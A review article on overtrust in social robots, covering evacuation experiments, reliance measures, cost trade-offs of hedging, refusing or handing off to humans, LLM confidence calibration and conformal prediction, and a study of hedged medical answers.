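# Robot uncertainty expressions, refusals and escalation to humans as safeguards against overtrust

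## Why people follow wrong robot advice, and what a safeguard has to change

Social robots are built to share a room with people and communicate with them through speech, gesture or movement. As these robots enter homes and workplaces, people will ask them about safety, and some of the answers will be wrong. Researchers in human–robot interaction use the term overtrust when a person believes a robot is more capable or reliable than it is. The research agenda *Overtrusting robots* particularly emphasizes human-like robots, because their likeness to people invites a different kind of trust than a robot arm in a car factory does.

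Someone who gets drain cleaner in one eye while unblocking a sink might ask the kitchen robot what to do. The right first step is to rinse the eye at once with plenty of water. A robot could plausibly recommend vinegar, on the theory that an acid neutralises the cleaner, but that would make the injury worse. Four safeguards might help. The robot can express uncertainty about this particular answer, for instance by saying that it is confident about rinsing but unsure how long this product needs. It can disclose its general limits, perhaps when the household first switches it on, by stating that it makes mistakes and cannot examine an injury. It can refuse to name any substance to put in the eye. Or it can hand the person over to a human by ringing a poison centre or the emergency number and keeping the line open. All four can also do harm. Someone who hears a hedge may stop rinsing after ten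 seconds, and a robot that refuses to discuss eye injuries at all withholds the instruction to rinse, which matters most in the first minute.

Whether the safeguards are worth that damage depends on how people treat bad advice from a robot when nothing holds them back.

### The Georgia Tech evacuation experiment

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with a simulated fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after watching it fail at something easier. They recruited participants at the Georgia Institute of Technology, most of them students, paid them ten dollars and did not mention any emergency. Each participant followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and steered by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. The robot went straight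 there for half the participants, but for the other half it first entered the wrong room and circled twice.

In the conference room, the participant closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read an unrelated magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the smoke alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the robot in the smoke, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs over it, was in the other direction. All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier.

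Georgia Tech's press release, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), gives the number of volunteers as 42, which includes 16 people from small exploratory variants that the team ran after the 26-person main study. Wagner, one of the experimenters, lists the groups in a slide deck, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. The main study had 13 people with the efficient robot and 13 with the circuitous one. The variants had five people with an immobilised robot, six with a robot that gave incorrect guidance during the emergency itself and, by subtraction, five with a broken robot. Robinette gave the outcome for all 42 in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016): 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. Since everyone in the main study followed the robot, the five exceptions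 were all in the variants, where the other 11 people did as the robot directed.

In one harsher variant, several participants saw the robot stop moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Some of them still followed it when the smoke came. In the incorrect-guidance variant, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture across the entrance and no visible way out. Most of the six participants did not take the safe route they had come in by, and some headed for the dark room. According to Georgia Tech, only obvious errors during the emergency itself led anyone to question the robot's directions.

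The main study is weaker evidence about wrong advice than its fame suggests. In the smoke, the robot pointed towards a real exit, so the people who followed it were not acting on a false instruction. Only 13 people had fresh evidence that the robot got lost, and all 13 followed it anyway. That result is compatible with a true rate of following as low as 75%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The robot's emergency instruction was plainly wrong only in the dark-room variant, which had six participants.

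The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure for people under time pressure. Wagner's slides partly support this explanation. Participants concentrated on the robot, few noticed the exit sign, and they said that they trusted the robot. But they also gave the emergency low scores for realism, although the scores for confusion shifted noticeably. A participant who suspects a drill loses little by following a robot that the experimenters had asked them to follow minutes earlier, so some of the 26 may have followed it because they thought the experiment required it.

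A later physical study found similar compliance in a larger sample. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with a robot, which then offered to lead people to a distant and less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants, some alone and some in groups, followed it. The robot again led to an actual exit, so the result supports a general readiness to follow but does not show how people treat a robot that has just made a mistake.

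### The same question on a screen

The same research group found people far less forgiving in simulation. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk find the exit of a maze that looked like an office. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. In the first round, the robot either drove straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, wandered and arrived after about 90, or drove to a corner with no exit and stopped. It did the same in the second round, but nobody told participants this in advance.

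One version of the experiment presented the maze as an emergency. Participants "survived" only if they got out before a 60-second on-screen countdown ended, and anyone who followed either faulty robot to the end did not. About 70% of the 129 participants chose the robot in the first round. Of the 30 it had guided well, 29 chose it again, compared with 31 of the 60 it had guided badly. Georgia Tech said in the press release that its simulation work showed people did not trust a robot after it had made mistakes, but in this experiment about half of the badly guided participants chose it again. Whether the robot had wandered or stopped made no detectable difference.

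After a single failure, about half the people in the on-screen maze stopped relying on the robot, but none of the 13 in the corridor did. The two settings differed in several ways at once. People in the corridor faced real smoke, a real alarm and a physical robot, and had to decide on the spot, while those in the maze sat safely at home and chose from a menu. Both settings involved time pressure, arguably more in the maze, where a clock counted tenths of a second.

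Danger alone does not explain the gap, because simulated danger made people less likely to choose the robot. A second version of the maze replaced survival with a one-dollar bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds. In that version, 85% chose the robot in the first round, compared with 70% when their simulated lives were at stake. Many in the emergency version wrote that they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, suggest that danger people actually feel may have a different effect, because they can share the blame with a robot that takes charge. This is a conjecture that no experiment described here has tested.

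How much harm a robot's error does may matter more than whether it erred. In the maze, the robot failed at the task people needed it for and they "died", whereas in the building it took a detour on the way to a survey. A simulated evacuation from 2019 helps to test this because it copied the order of events in the building: a robot led remote participants to a meeting room, with or without mistakes, before an emergency began. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports that 75% followed a robot that offered to lead them out, and 60% if it had erred earlier. This 15-point drop is much smaller than the one in the maze, which fits the idea that a harmless mistake counts for less. Still, only 60% followed the erring robot in the simulation, compared with everyone in the physical building.

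Other people influenced participants in the 2019 simulation more than the robot's record did. When participants saw a crowd running the opposite way, 45% followed a robot that had made no mistake and fewer than 12% followed one that had. How the robots gave directions also mattered. Only 27% complied when robots stood at junctions and pointed, passing the evacuee from one to the next, even when the robots had made no mistake and there was no crowd. This makes the corridor result even more surprising, because the 2016 robot also directed people by pointing.

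No experiment has isolated the effect of a robot's physical presence by keeping the error and the emergency the same. Robinette and colleagues say they cannot tell whether on-screen or in-person studies come closer to behaviour in a real fire, and Wagner describes the results of physical tests of earlier simulations as mixed. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes his group's use of virtual reality as a compromise. Screen studies probably understate how readily people follow a household robot in the same room, but by how much is unknown.

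Speech can also make people more likely to follow a robot. In another simulated evacuation, where the robot's directions went against the movement of a crowd, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that people were more inclined to follow a robot that explained itself. In simulations by Robinette's group, a well-timed apology or promise persuaded people to follow a robot again. These results suggest that a more talkative robot won't necessarily be safer, because words that sound candid can raise compliance whether or not the next instruction is any good.

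### Overtrust on ordinary days

Most of a household robot's advice will come outside emergencies, where overtrust grows more slowly. In a video-based experiment, Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine going on a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between going on safari, where they could not telephone, and making a dull drive to another village to check on the feeding and raise the alarm if it had failed. The robot worked without fault for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth. The cat died if the participant went on safari on all three days.

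Trust rose quickly as the uneventful days went by, and participants checked on the robot less often. Some had also seen a demonstration of the robot's skill or read reports from other users, but these had little effect, or one that soon faded as participants gained their own experience. The cat was imaginary and participants clicked through the four weeks in one sitting, so the study is only a weak approximation of living with the robot. The pattern is still plausible. Checking less after twenty good days is reasonable, because those days are real evidence about the robot. The mistake is to treat the absence of accidents so far as proof that the robot can handle everything. The pattern also suggests that a warning on the first day will have to compete with weeks of good service.

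### Trust, reliance and the difference between them

Robinette and colleagues use a standard definition from automation research, by Lee and See, in which trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They combine it with Wagner's narrower definition, in which trust is a belief that the other party will act to reduce a risk one has taken. *Trust and the Discrepancy between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, by Malle, Fischer and colleagues, treats trust as a set of expectations about the robot's capabilities, so the danger lies in the gap between those expectations and what the robot can do.

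Reliance is what a person does with a robot's advice. It often rises and falls with trust, but in the maze experiments some people used a robot they did not report trusting. In the version with the money bonus, 42 of the 60 people who had seen a faulty robot chose it again, and 20 of those 42 did not report trusting it. Twelve of the 20 gave curiosity as their reason. The correlation between reported trust and use of the robot in the second round was 0.42 in this version and 0.75 when simulated survival was at stake. Even with survival at stake, 10 of the 31 people who returned to a faulty robot did not report trusting it. A designer who measures only reported trust can therefore conclude that a warning has worked when people still follow the robot's advice. Ullrich and colleagues instead treat use as a measure of trust, while acknowledging that habit and other factors also affect use.

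Three terms describe the behaviour:

- Overreliance is following advice that is wrong.
- Underreliance is ignoring advice that is right.
- Appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and it improves only if the person gets better at telling the two apart.

By these definitions, all 26 people in the main evacuation study may have overtrusted the robot, but the clearest overreliance came from those who set off towards the dark room. The definitions also mean that a warning does not succeed if it only makes people follow less advice, good and bad alike. That reduces overreliance but increases underreliance, without helping people tell good advice from bad.

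### What a caution has to achieve

In a hypothetical example of this tradeoff, a household robot gives 1,000 pieces of safety advice, of which 100 are wrong. People follow 80% of the wrong advice and 90% of the right advice, so they act on 80 wrong instructions and ignore 90 right ones. The manufacturer then adds a caution to every answer, and people follow only 60% of the wrong advice and 70% of the right advice. They now act on 60 wrong instructions, 20 fewer than before, but ignore 270 right ones, 180 more than before. The caution reduces harm overall only if following a wrong answer does, on average, more than nine times as much harm as ignoring a right one.

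Suppose instead that the robot attaches the same caution to only 200 answers, including 80 of the 100 wrong ones. If people respond to the caution as before, they follow 48 of those 80 wrong answers instead of 64, and 84 of the 120 right answers instead of 108. That makes 16 fewer wrong answers followed and 24 more right ones ignored, so the break-even ratio falls to 1.5.

| | Wrong advice followed (of 100) | Right advice ignored (of 900) | Harm ratio at which the caution breaks even |
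|---|---|---|---|
| No caution | 80 | 90 | |
| Caution on all 1,000 answers | 60 | 270 | 9 |
| Caution on 200 selected answers | 64 | 114 | 1.5 |

The general rule behind the last column is short:

break-even ratio = (right answers with a caution × drop in following them) ÷ (wrong answers with a caution × drop in following them)

In both cases the caution lowers following by 20 points for right and wrong answers alike. The drops cancel, so the break-even harm ratio equals the odds that a cautioned answer is right, which are 900 to 100 in one case and 120 to 80 in the other. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, a caution on every answer would need a harm ratio of 99 to break even. A blanket warning therefore performs worse as the robot becomes more reliable, yet reliable robots are the ones people stop checking.

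Under this formula, a designer can improve which answers get a caution and how people respond to it. The first depends on how well the robot can estimate its own chance of error. For the second, suppose a caution tells people how to check the answer, such as by reading the label on the bottle, and lowers following by 40 percentage points for wrong advice but only 10 for right advice. Even if the robot added this caution to all 1,000 answers, it would stop 40 people from acting on wrong advice and lead 90 to ignore right advice, a ratio of 2.25 right answers ignored for each wrong one.

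The same calculation applies to refusal, which reduces following to zero. If the robot declined to answer the 200 selected questions, it would prevent all 64 cases of following wrong advice but lose all 108 cases of following right advice, or about 1.7 lost for each one prevented. Handing the question to a human expert improves on refusal to the extent that the expert responds in time and gives better advice than the robot would have.

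The harm ratio depends on the question. If someone asks whether an old ladder will hold, ignoring a correct yes means a trip to borrow another ladder, while following a wrong yes can break their neck. The ratio may then exceed nine, the level above which even the blanket caution does more good than harm. If someone has drain cleaner in their eye, ignoring a correct instruction to rinse may be about as bad as following a wrong one. The ratio is then close to one, and on these figures even the well-aimed caution does more harm than good, because it needs a ratio above 1.5.

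## How a robot decides whether to answer, hedge, refuse or hand off

Caution is most useful when a robot applies it to its wrong answers, so the robot has to estimate which answers are wrong. In a robot built on a large language model, a program trained to predict text, the decision takes four steps. Speech recognition and a camera turn the situation into text, the language model drafts an answer, a calculation estimates the chance that the draft is right, and a rule uses that estimate to choose whether to answer, hedge, refuse or hand off to a human.

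Suppose someone has just poured bleach into a toilet, holds up a second bottle and asks the robot, "Can I use this on it now?" The right answer is no, because the bottle contains an acidic limescale remover, which gives off chlorine gas when it meets bleach. To work this out, the robot needs its speech software to have recognized the word "bleach" a few sentences earlier and its vision software to identify the bottle. The language model then drafts its answer from the output of both.

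The wording of a draft answer is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) cites a Columbia Journalism Review test in which chatbots had to identify news articles from a snippet. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. A robot therefore needs some way other than the wording to estimate whether its draft is right.

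### Four ways to estimate the chance of being right

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives a score for the whole answer, but that score depends heavily on length and phrasing. "No", "No, don't" and "Don't, those two make a poisonous gas" are the same advice, yet the probability is split between them. Software can avoid this by turning the question into multiple choice. The model first lists candidate answers (A, yes; B, no; C, only after flushing) and then picks a letter, so each answer's score is the probability of a single token.

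The training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant distorts its probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after this training on a standard set of exam questions. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but the typical gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 13.1 points, and the usual chat format added another 2.7. The paper cites earlier research that traces part of the problem to reward models, the programs that score answers during training, because they tend to give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are right.

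Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in each reply, and measure how much the replies agree. The software groups replies by meaning, so differences in phrasing don't count, and the spread across the groups is called semantic entropy. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared several methods on 1,810 clinical exam questions with ten open models, and semantic entropy did best overall. It took ten replies per question, which adds computing and possibly delay. It also fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, because the replies agree even though they are wrong.

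The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage or in words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the same answer appeared as a message from the user, which they call an ownership bias. The gap averaged 18 percentage points when the models stated a number and 27 when they chose from a scale of words. Presenting the model's draft answer as the user's suggestion reduced the overconfidence without retraining, and a robot's software could do the same. Stated confidence also shifts with the subject and the conversation. Ulmer and colleagues measured calibration errors of up to 44% in five commercial models, and in some cases words such as "certainly" were more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

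Finally, a separate program can learn to predict whether a draft is right. Testoni and Calixto built a very small checker for two models that write out their reasoning before answering. It used only the length of the reasoning, how many questions the model asked itself and how often the word "Wait" appeared. After training on 40% of the questions, it did nearly as well as semantic entropy on the other 60% while needing only one reply per question. But the test questions came from the same exams as the training questions. The checker will also produce a score for something absent from those exams, such as a half-empty bottle with no label, and this test doesn't show whether that score would be reliable.

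### Measuring calibration

An estimate is calibrated if the stated confidence matches how often the answers turn out right. To measure this, researchers sort test answers into buckets by stated confidence and compare each bucket's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket:

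calibration error = sum over buckets of (answers in bucket ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems, gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that make the calculation concrete. These come from the test condition that the audit labels "buried":

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap (points) |
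|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–79% | 2 | 75.0% | 0.0% | 75.0 |
| 80–89% | 3 | 86.0% | 33.3% | 52.7 |
| 90–100% | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 17.0 |

The weighted average across these three buckets is about 19 points, or 0.19 on the scale that most papers use. Nearly all of it comes from the top bucket, because the others have only two or three answers, too few to draw much from. In the audit's "clean" condition, the top bucket held 123 answers with an average confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right.

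An estimate can have a low calibration error without being useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about constant predictors. For example, a robot that is right nine times in ten and attaches "90% sure" to everything it says is perfectly calibrated, but this is the same blanket caution as in the earlier example. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and discrimination.

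Recent models vary widely on these measures. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 0.069 and got 76% of answers right, while GPT-5 had an error of 0.067 and got 77% right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, had an error of 0.344 and got 55% right. Its size alone does not explain this, since the smallest GPT-5 model had an error of 0.083. A human tester had the lowest error.

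Calibration matters most when a robot's confidence is high, because that is when it answers without caution. Average calibration error can hide differences at that level. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an average error of 0.12 on tasks with mathematical proofs, but at the highest confidence level GPT-5.2's error was 0.008 and Gemini's was 0.12. In that test, a robot could act on "very sure" from GPT-5.2 but not from Gemini.

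In health, the best evidence comes from Testoni and Calixto, who found that calibration varied with the medical specialty and the type of question. DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate model on paediatrics, at about 89%, but Llama-3.1-70B was better calibrated there, at about 85% accuracy. Questions about procedures, probably the closest of their six types to a robot's first-aid instructions, were particularly hard. Only a biomedical version of Llama got more than 70% of them right, and its calibration and discrimination on those questions were the worst of the models compared. A manufacturer that tests calibration on health questions in general could easily miss such a weakness.

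The published figures come from exam questions with one correct option and all the relevant facts on the page. Someone asking about a bottle in a dim bathroom gives a robot less information, so the figures are probably a best case for a home.

### Asking for help when more than one option remains

A robot can also do without a trustworthy confidence percentage by keeping every answer it cannot rule out. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that does this using a statistical method called conformal prediction. In the paper's standard example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

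KnowNo has a language model propose up to four next actions and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option. To decide which options to keep, KnowNo uses a calibration set of 400 example scenarios, which the researchers collected and labelled with the correct actions in one and a half to four hours. They recorded the probability the model gave to the correct action in each scenario.

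Suppose the designer wants the right action to be among the options kept at least 85% of the time. Conformal prediction ranks the 400 recorded probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 341st as the threshold (401 × 0.85, rounded up). If the threshold is 0.20, the robot keeps every option with at least that probability. With the plastic bowl at 0.55 and the metal bowl at 0.35, it keeps both and asks which one the person means. With the plastic bowl at 0.90, it keeps only that option and acts. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the calibration set, the probability of its correct action is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it is at or above the threshold at least 85% of the time. KnowNo sets the threshold slightly lower so that the 85% guarantee holds for 99% of possible calibration sets.

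The guarantee does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A worse model leaves more options above the threshold, so the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model, Google's PaLM 2, with GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards the letters D and E, the plans still met the 85% target. However, the robot asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

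They also tested KnowNo with PaLM 2 on physical robots, against a simpler method that adds options until their raw probabilities reach a chosen total, and against a robot that never asked:

| Test | Method | Plan correct | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food on a table (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
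| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Most of the gain comes from asking for help, and conformal prediction lets the robot succeed as often while asking somewhat less. The robot still asked in two thirds of the kitchen trials. The robots planned more tasks correctly than they completed because they sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

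A harder test has since weakened the case made by these 2023 results. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, one ambiguous and one clear. The robot typically either always asked for help or never did. In most cases the conformal methods captured the intended action less often than a simple prompt that had the model label its choice "certain" or "uncertain". When KnowNo was rerun on the instructions from its original kitchen test, the results were similar to those of Ren and colleagues, so the harder instructions are the likely cause of the weaker performance. The four language models tested, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, were already old, and a current one might separate the pairs better. The scoring is also debatable on safety grounds, because it counts a request for help as correct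 only when the ambiguity concerns personal preference, so a robot that asks which plate is safe in the microwave loses points.

Other researchers have kept the method and tried to reduce the number of questions the robot asks. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduced requests for help by training the planning model so that fewer options pass the threshold. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a model that uses images and text to check a robot's possible actions before it moves.

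### What the guarantee covers

The 85% is an average over scenarios like those in the calibration set, so failures can cluster. If 5% of the calibration scenarios involve poisons, the method could exclude the right action in all of them and still meet the target, provided it kept the right action in about 90% of the rest. Testoni and Calixto saw milder clustering when they tried a conformal method on clinical questions with a 90% target. The biomedical model reached 90.1% overall but only 86.2% on infectious diseases. Llama-3.1-70B missed the target overall, at 85.5%, and kept barely more than one option per question.

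The guarantee no longer holds when the home differs from the calibration data. Examples collected in an office kitchen contain few unlabelled bottles, pets or toddlers, and people presumably ask different things in an emergency than at other times. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration set from its own household, but emergencies are rare, so that set would contain hardly any. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text description covers the whole scene and that the robot can execute the plan it chooses.

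KnowNo also assumes that the person who helps will answer correctly, and this assumption causes the most trouble for safety advice. Someone who asks for "the bowl" knows which bowl they mean, so the robot can simply ask them. Someone who asks whether a limescale remover is safe does not know the answer, so it is no use for the robot to reply "Do you mean yes or no?" Lin and colleagues make the same distinction: a robot should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, but look up the answer or defer to someone else when it lacks knowledge. A single confidence score does not distinguish these cases, and KnowNo was built mainly for ambiguity. When KnowNo's set of plausible answers to a safety question contains more than one, the robot should turn to the product label or a human expert instead of asking the user to choose.

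### The rule that picks the response

Once the robot has an estimate, the choice of response depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let wrong advice that the person follows cost 100 units of harm, leaving the person without help cost 10, and a handoff to a human expert cost 4. Right advice costs nothing. If the chance that the draft is right is p, then:

expected cost of answering = 100 × (1 − p)

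If a wrong answer costs 100, a handoff 4 and a refusal 10, a robot that is 97% confident should answer, because the expected cost of answering is 3. At 95% confidence that cost is 5, so the robot should hand off. The switch comes at 96%. If nobody is reachable, the robot should refuse only when its confidence is below 90%. Lin and colleagues trace this kind of threshold to a rejection rule that Chow published in 1970. The cost of a handoff also has to include the expert's own errors. The 4 might consist of 1 for an expert who is wrong once in a hundred cases and 3 for the wait and the expert's time.

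The same calculation applies to hedging. Suppose a hedge makes 20% of people disregard the advice, whether it is right or wrong, and leaves them as badly off as if the robot had refused. The expected loss from hedging is then 80% of the loss from answering plus 20% of the loss from refusing, so it can't be lower than both. A hedge helps only if people disregard wrong advice more often than right advice. Suppose the caution in the earlier example, which sends people to the label, makes 40% drop the advice when it is wrong and only 10% when it is right. At 90% confidence, the expected loss from hedging is then 7.3, against 10 for either a plain answer or a refusal. When no expert is reachable, this hedge has the lowest expected loss at confidence levels between about 86% and 97%. Experiments are needed to find out whether real listeners respond this way.

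All of this assumes that the robot's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it states 97% but is right 90% of the time, it will answer under this rule even though the expected loss is 10, two and a half times that of handing off. The gap is larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose stated confidence of 98.5% implies an expected loss of 1.5 for answering. Only 82.9% of its answers were right, so the actual figure is about 17, which is more than the loss from refusing. The audit included no household safety questions, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't predict how a robot would perform.

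Designers can correct such an estimate by treating "98.5%" as 83%. But when nearly every answer falls in the same bucket, the correction sends nearly every question to the expert. On these costs, that is still the cheaper option, at 4 per question, but the robot's estimate no longer affects the choice. The correction also needs a lot of data. To measure accuracy near the 96% threshold to within one percentage point, a manufacturer would need about 1,500 labelled answers at that confidence level, and more for each kind of question on which the model's calibration differs.

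The rule makes other simplifications:

- People follow whatever the robot says, although many in the on-screen maze did not.
- Every wrong answer does the same harm. A wrong answer about limescale remover in a closed bathroom could cost far more than 100. At 1,000, the robot should hand off unless it is more than 99.6% sure.
- Being left without help always costs 10. For someone with drain cleaner in their eye it might cost 80, and the robot should then refuse only if its advice is less than 20% likely to be right.
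- The handoff works and takes the same time in every case.

The penalties therefore have to vary with the question, and someone has to choose them. A manufacturer that worries more about lawsuits over bad advice than about people left without help will set the penalty for refusal too low, and its robot will refuse too often.

### Errors the estimate misses

The estimate applies to the question the language model received, which may not be the one the person asked. If the speech software hears "I've just rinsed the toilet" instead of "I've just bleached the toilet", the model may be right to assign 99% to "Yes, go ahead" as an answer to the misheard question. Sampling ten replies would not reveal the error, because all ten start from the same transcript.

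A designer can roughly include the chance of mishearing in the estimate. If the robot hears correctly 98% of the time, identifies the bottle correctly 97% of the time and, given both, answers correctly 97% of the time, all three go well about 92% of the time. On the costs above, answering then has an expected cost of nearly 8, so a robot that looked ready to answer should hand off. Multiplying assumes that the errors are independent, and Lin and colleagues show how far off the result can be when they are not. Two steps that each succeed half the time both succeed with probability one quarter if they are independent. If the same coin toss decides both, the true probability is one half when both succeed on heads, and zero when one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. Steam and poor light in a bathroom might well cause trouble for the microphone and the camera together. Repeating the facts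 back ("You've used bleach, and that's limescale remover?") takes a few seconds and catches both mishearing and misidentification, if the person knows what is in the bottle.

A robot may lack the information it needs to recognize a hazard. Its camera may show a bottle of cleaner but not that the window is shut, or that somebody poured a different cleaner into the toilet an hour ago. No calculation on the model's output can account for a fact missing from its input, unless the software has a list of things to ask before it answers a question about cleaning products.

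The remaining case is a robot that states a falsehood confidently. Lin and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Kalai and Vempala, which shows that even a calibrated language model must invent some facts of the sort that appear only once in its training data. The ingredients of an obscure cleaning product are plausibly such facts. If the model fills the gap with the usual recipe for that type of cleaner, its token probabilities will be high, its repeated answers will agree and its stated confidence will be near 100%. The label on the bottle is a better guide than any of these measures, and a robot that can read it aloud has less need to estimate.

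## What people do when a robot says it is unsure

Given the harms assumed earlier, a robot's hedge is useful only if people then reject wrong advice more often than right advice. Researchers have tested this mainly with written answers on a screen. Fewer studies look at how robots can show doubt through movement.

### What each kind of hedge asks of the listener

In the earlier bathroom example, a person has bleach in the toilet and is holding a second bottle. A robot that is fairly sure this bottle holds limescale remover could show its remaining doubt in at least six ways.

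| Form | What the robot does | What the listener has to do |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but I think that's limescale remover" | Judge how good this robot's guesses are |
| Impersonal hedge | "It's not clear, but that looks like limescale remover" | Work out whether the robot or the bottle is the problem |
| Verbal probability | "That's probably limescale remover" | Turn a word into a rough chance |
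| Percentage | "I'm 80% sure that's limescale remover" | Decide whether 80% is enough |
| Marked passages | Shades the doubtful words on its screen, or gives its confidence in each part of the answer | Decide whether the doubtful part matters |
| Hesitation, gesture or gaze | Pauses, or reaches for the bottle and draws back | Notice the movement and guess what it refers to |

People attach different probabilities to words such as "probably". *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) cites older research in which each person interpreted such phrases consistently, but interpretations varied widely between people. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a 2020 study of human–robot interaction by Bartneck and Moltchanova, where phrases such as "likely" and "almost certainly" matched numerical probabilities only imperfectly. If a robot says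 a product is "probably fine", one person might take that to mean 70% and another 95%. With the costs given earlier, acting on the advice is better than going without help only above 90%, so the first person would have a reason to stop and the second a reason to pour.

A percentage avoids that problem, but it helps only if the robot is calibrated and the listener can use the number. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that people, including experts, often misread numerical uncertainty. A movement is even vaguer, since a robot that draws its arm back from the bottle may be unsure what is inside or unsure of its grip.

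### A medical search tool that hedged at random

Kim and colleagues ran the largest experiment on hedged wording described here. In September 2023 they asked 404 people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, eight yes-or-no medical questions. They picked questions that most lay people could not answer and a search engine would not answer directly. Participants could look up anything they liked. Most also saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search tool. These were lightly edited answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

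The participants fell into four groups:

- 114 people never saw the tool.
- 104 saw it give plain answers.
- 92 saw it hedge half its answers in the first person, for example "I'm not sure, but I would guess".
- 94 saw it hedge half its answers impersonally, for example "It's not clear, but it seems like".

The hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, and the rest stayed the same. Hedges appeared on randomly chosen answers, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

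| Group | Gave the tool's answer when it was wrong | Gave the tool's answer when it was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 67.0% | 88.5% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 52.2% | 90.2% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 59.9% | 88.7% | 67.9% |
| No tool | 35.3% | 77.9% | 74.2% |

The bottom row shows how often people reached the same answers without the tool. When the tool was wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges gave the wrong answer almost twice as often as people without the tool. First-person hedges cut that difference by nearly half, and people accepted right answers as readily as they did without hedges. Overreliance, as defined here, fell and underreliance did not rise, so people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

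Kim and colleagues planned the comparison of overall accuracy in advance, and the gain from first-person hedges was statistically significant. They decided afterwards to analyze the tool's right and wrong answers separately, and that analysis rests on four questions of each kind. Even with hedging, people still relied on the tool too much, giving its wrong answer about half the time.

People without the tool did best overall, but the tool was wrong far more often than a commercial product is likely to be. If the rates in the table held for a tool that was right nine times in ten, people's accuracy would be about 77% without it, 83% with plain answers and 86% with first-person hedges.

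The hedges were random, so they probably helped people tell right answers from wrong ones by prompting them to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. They based their final answer on the tool's answer 57% of the time when it hedged and 73% when it did not. Thirteen participants wrote that the tool's doubt had led them to use a search engine, and eleven that it had led them to the links under the answer.

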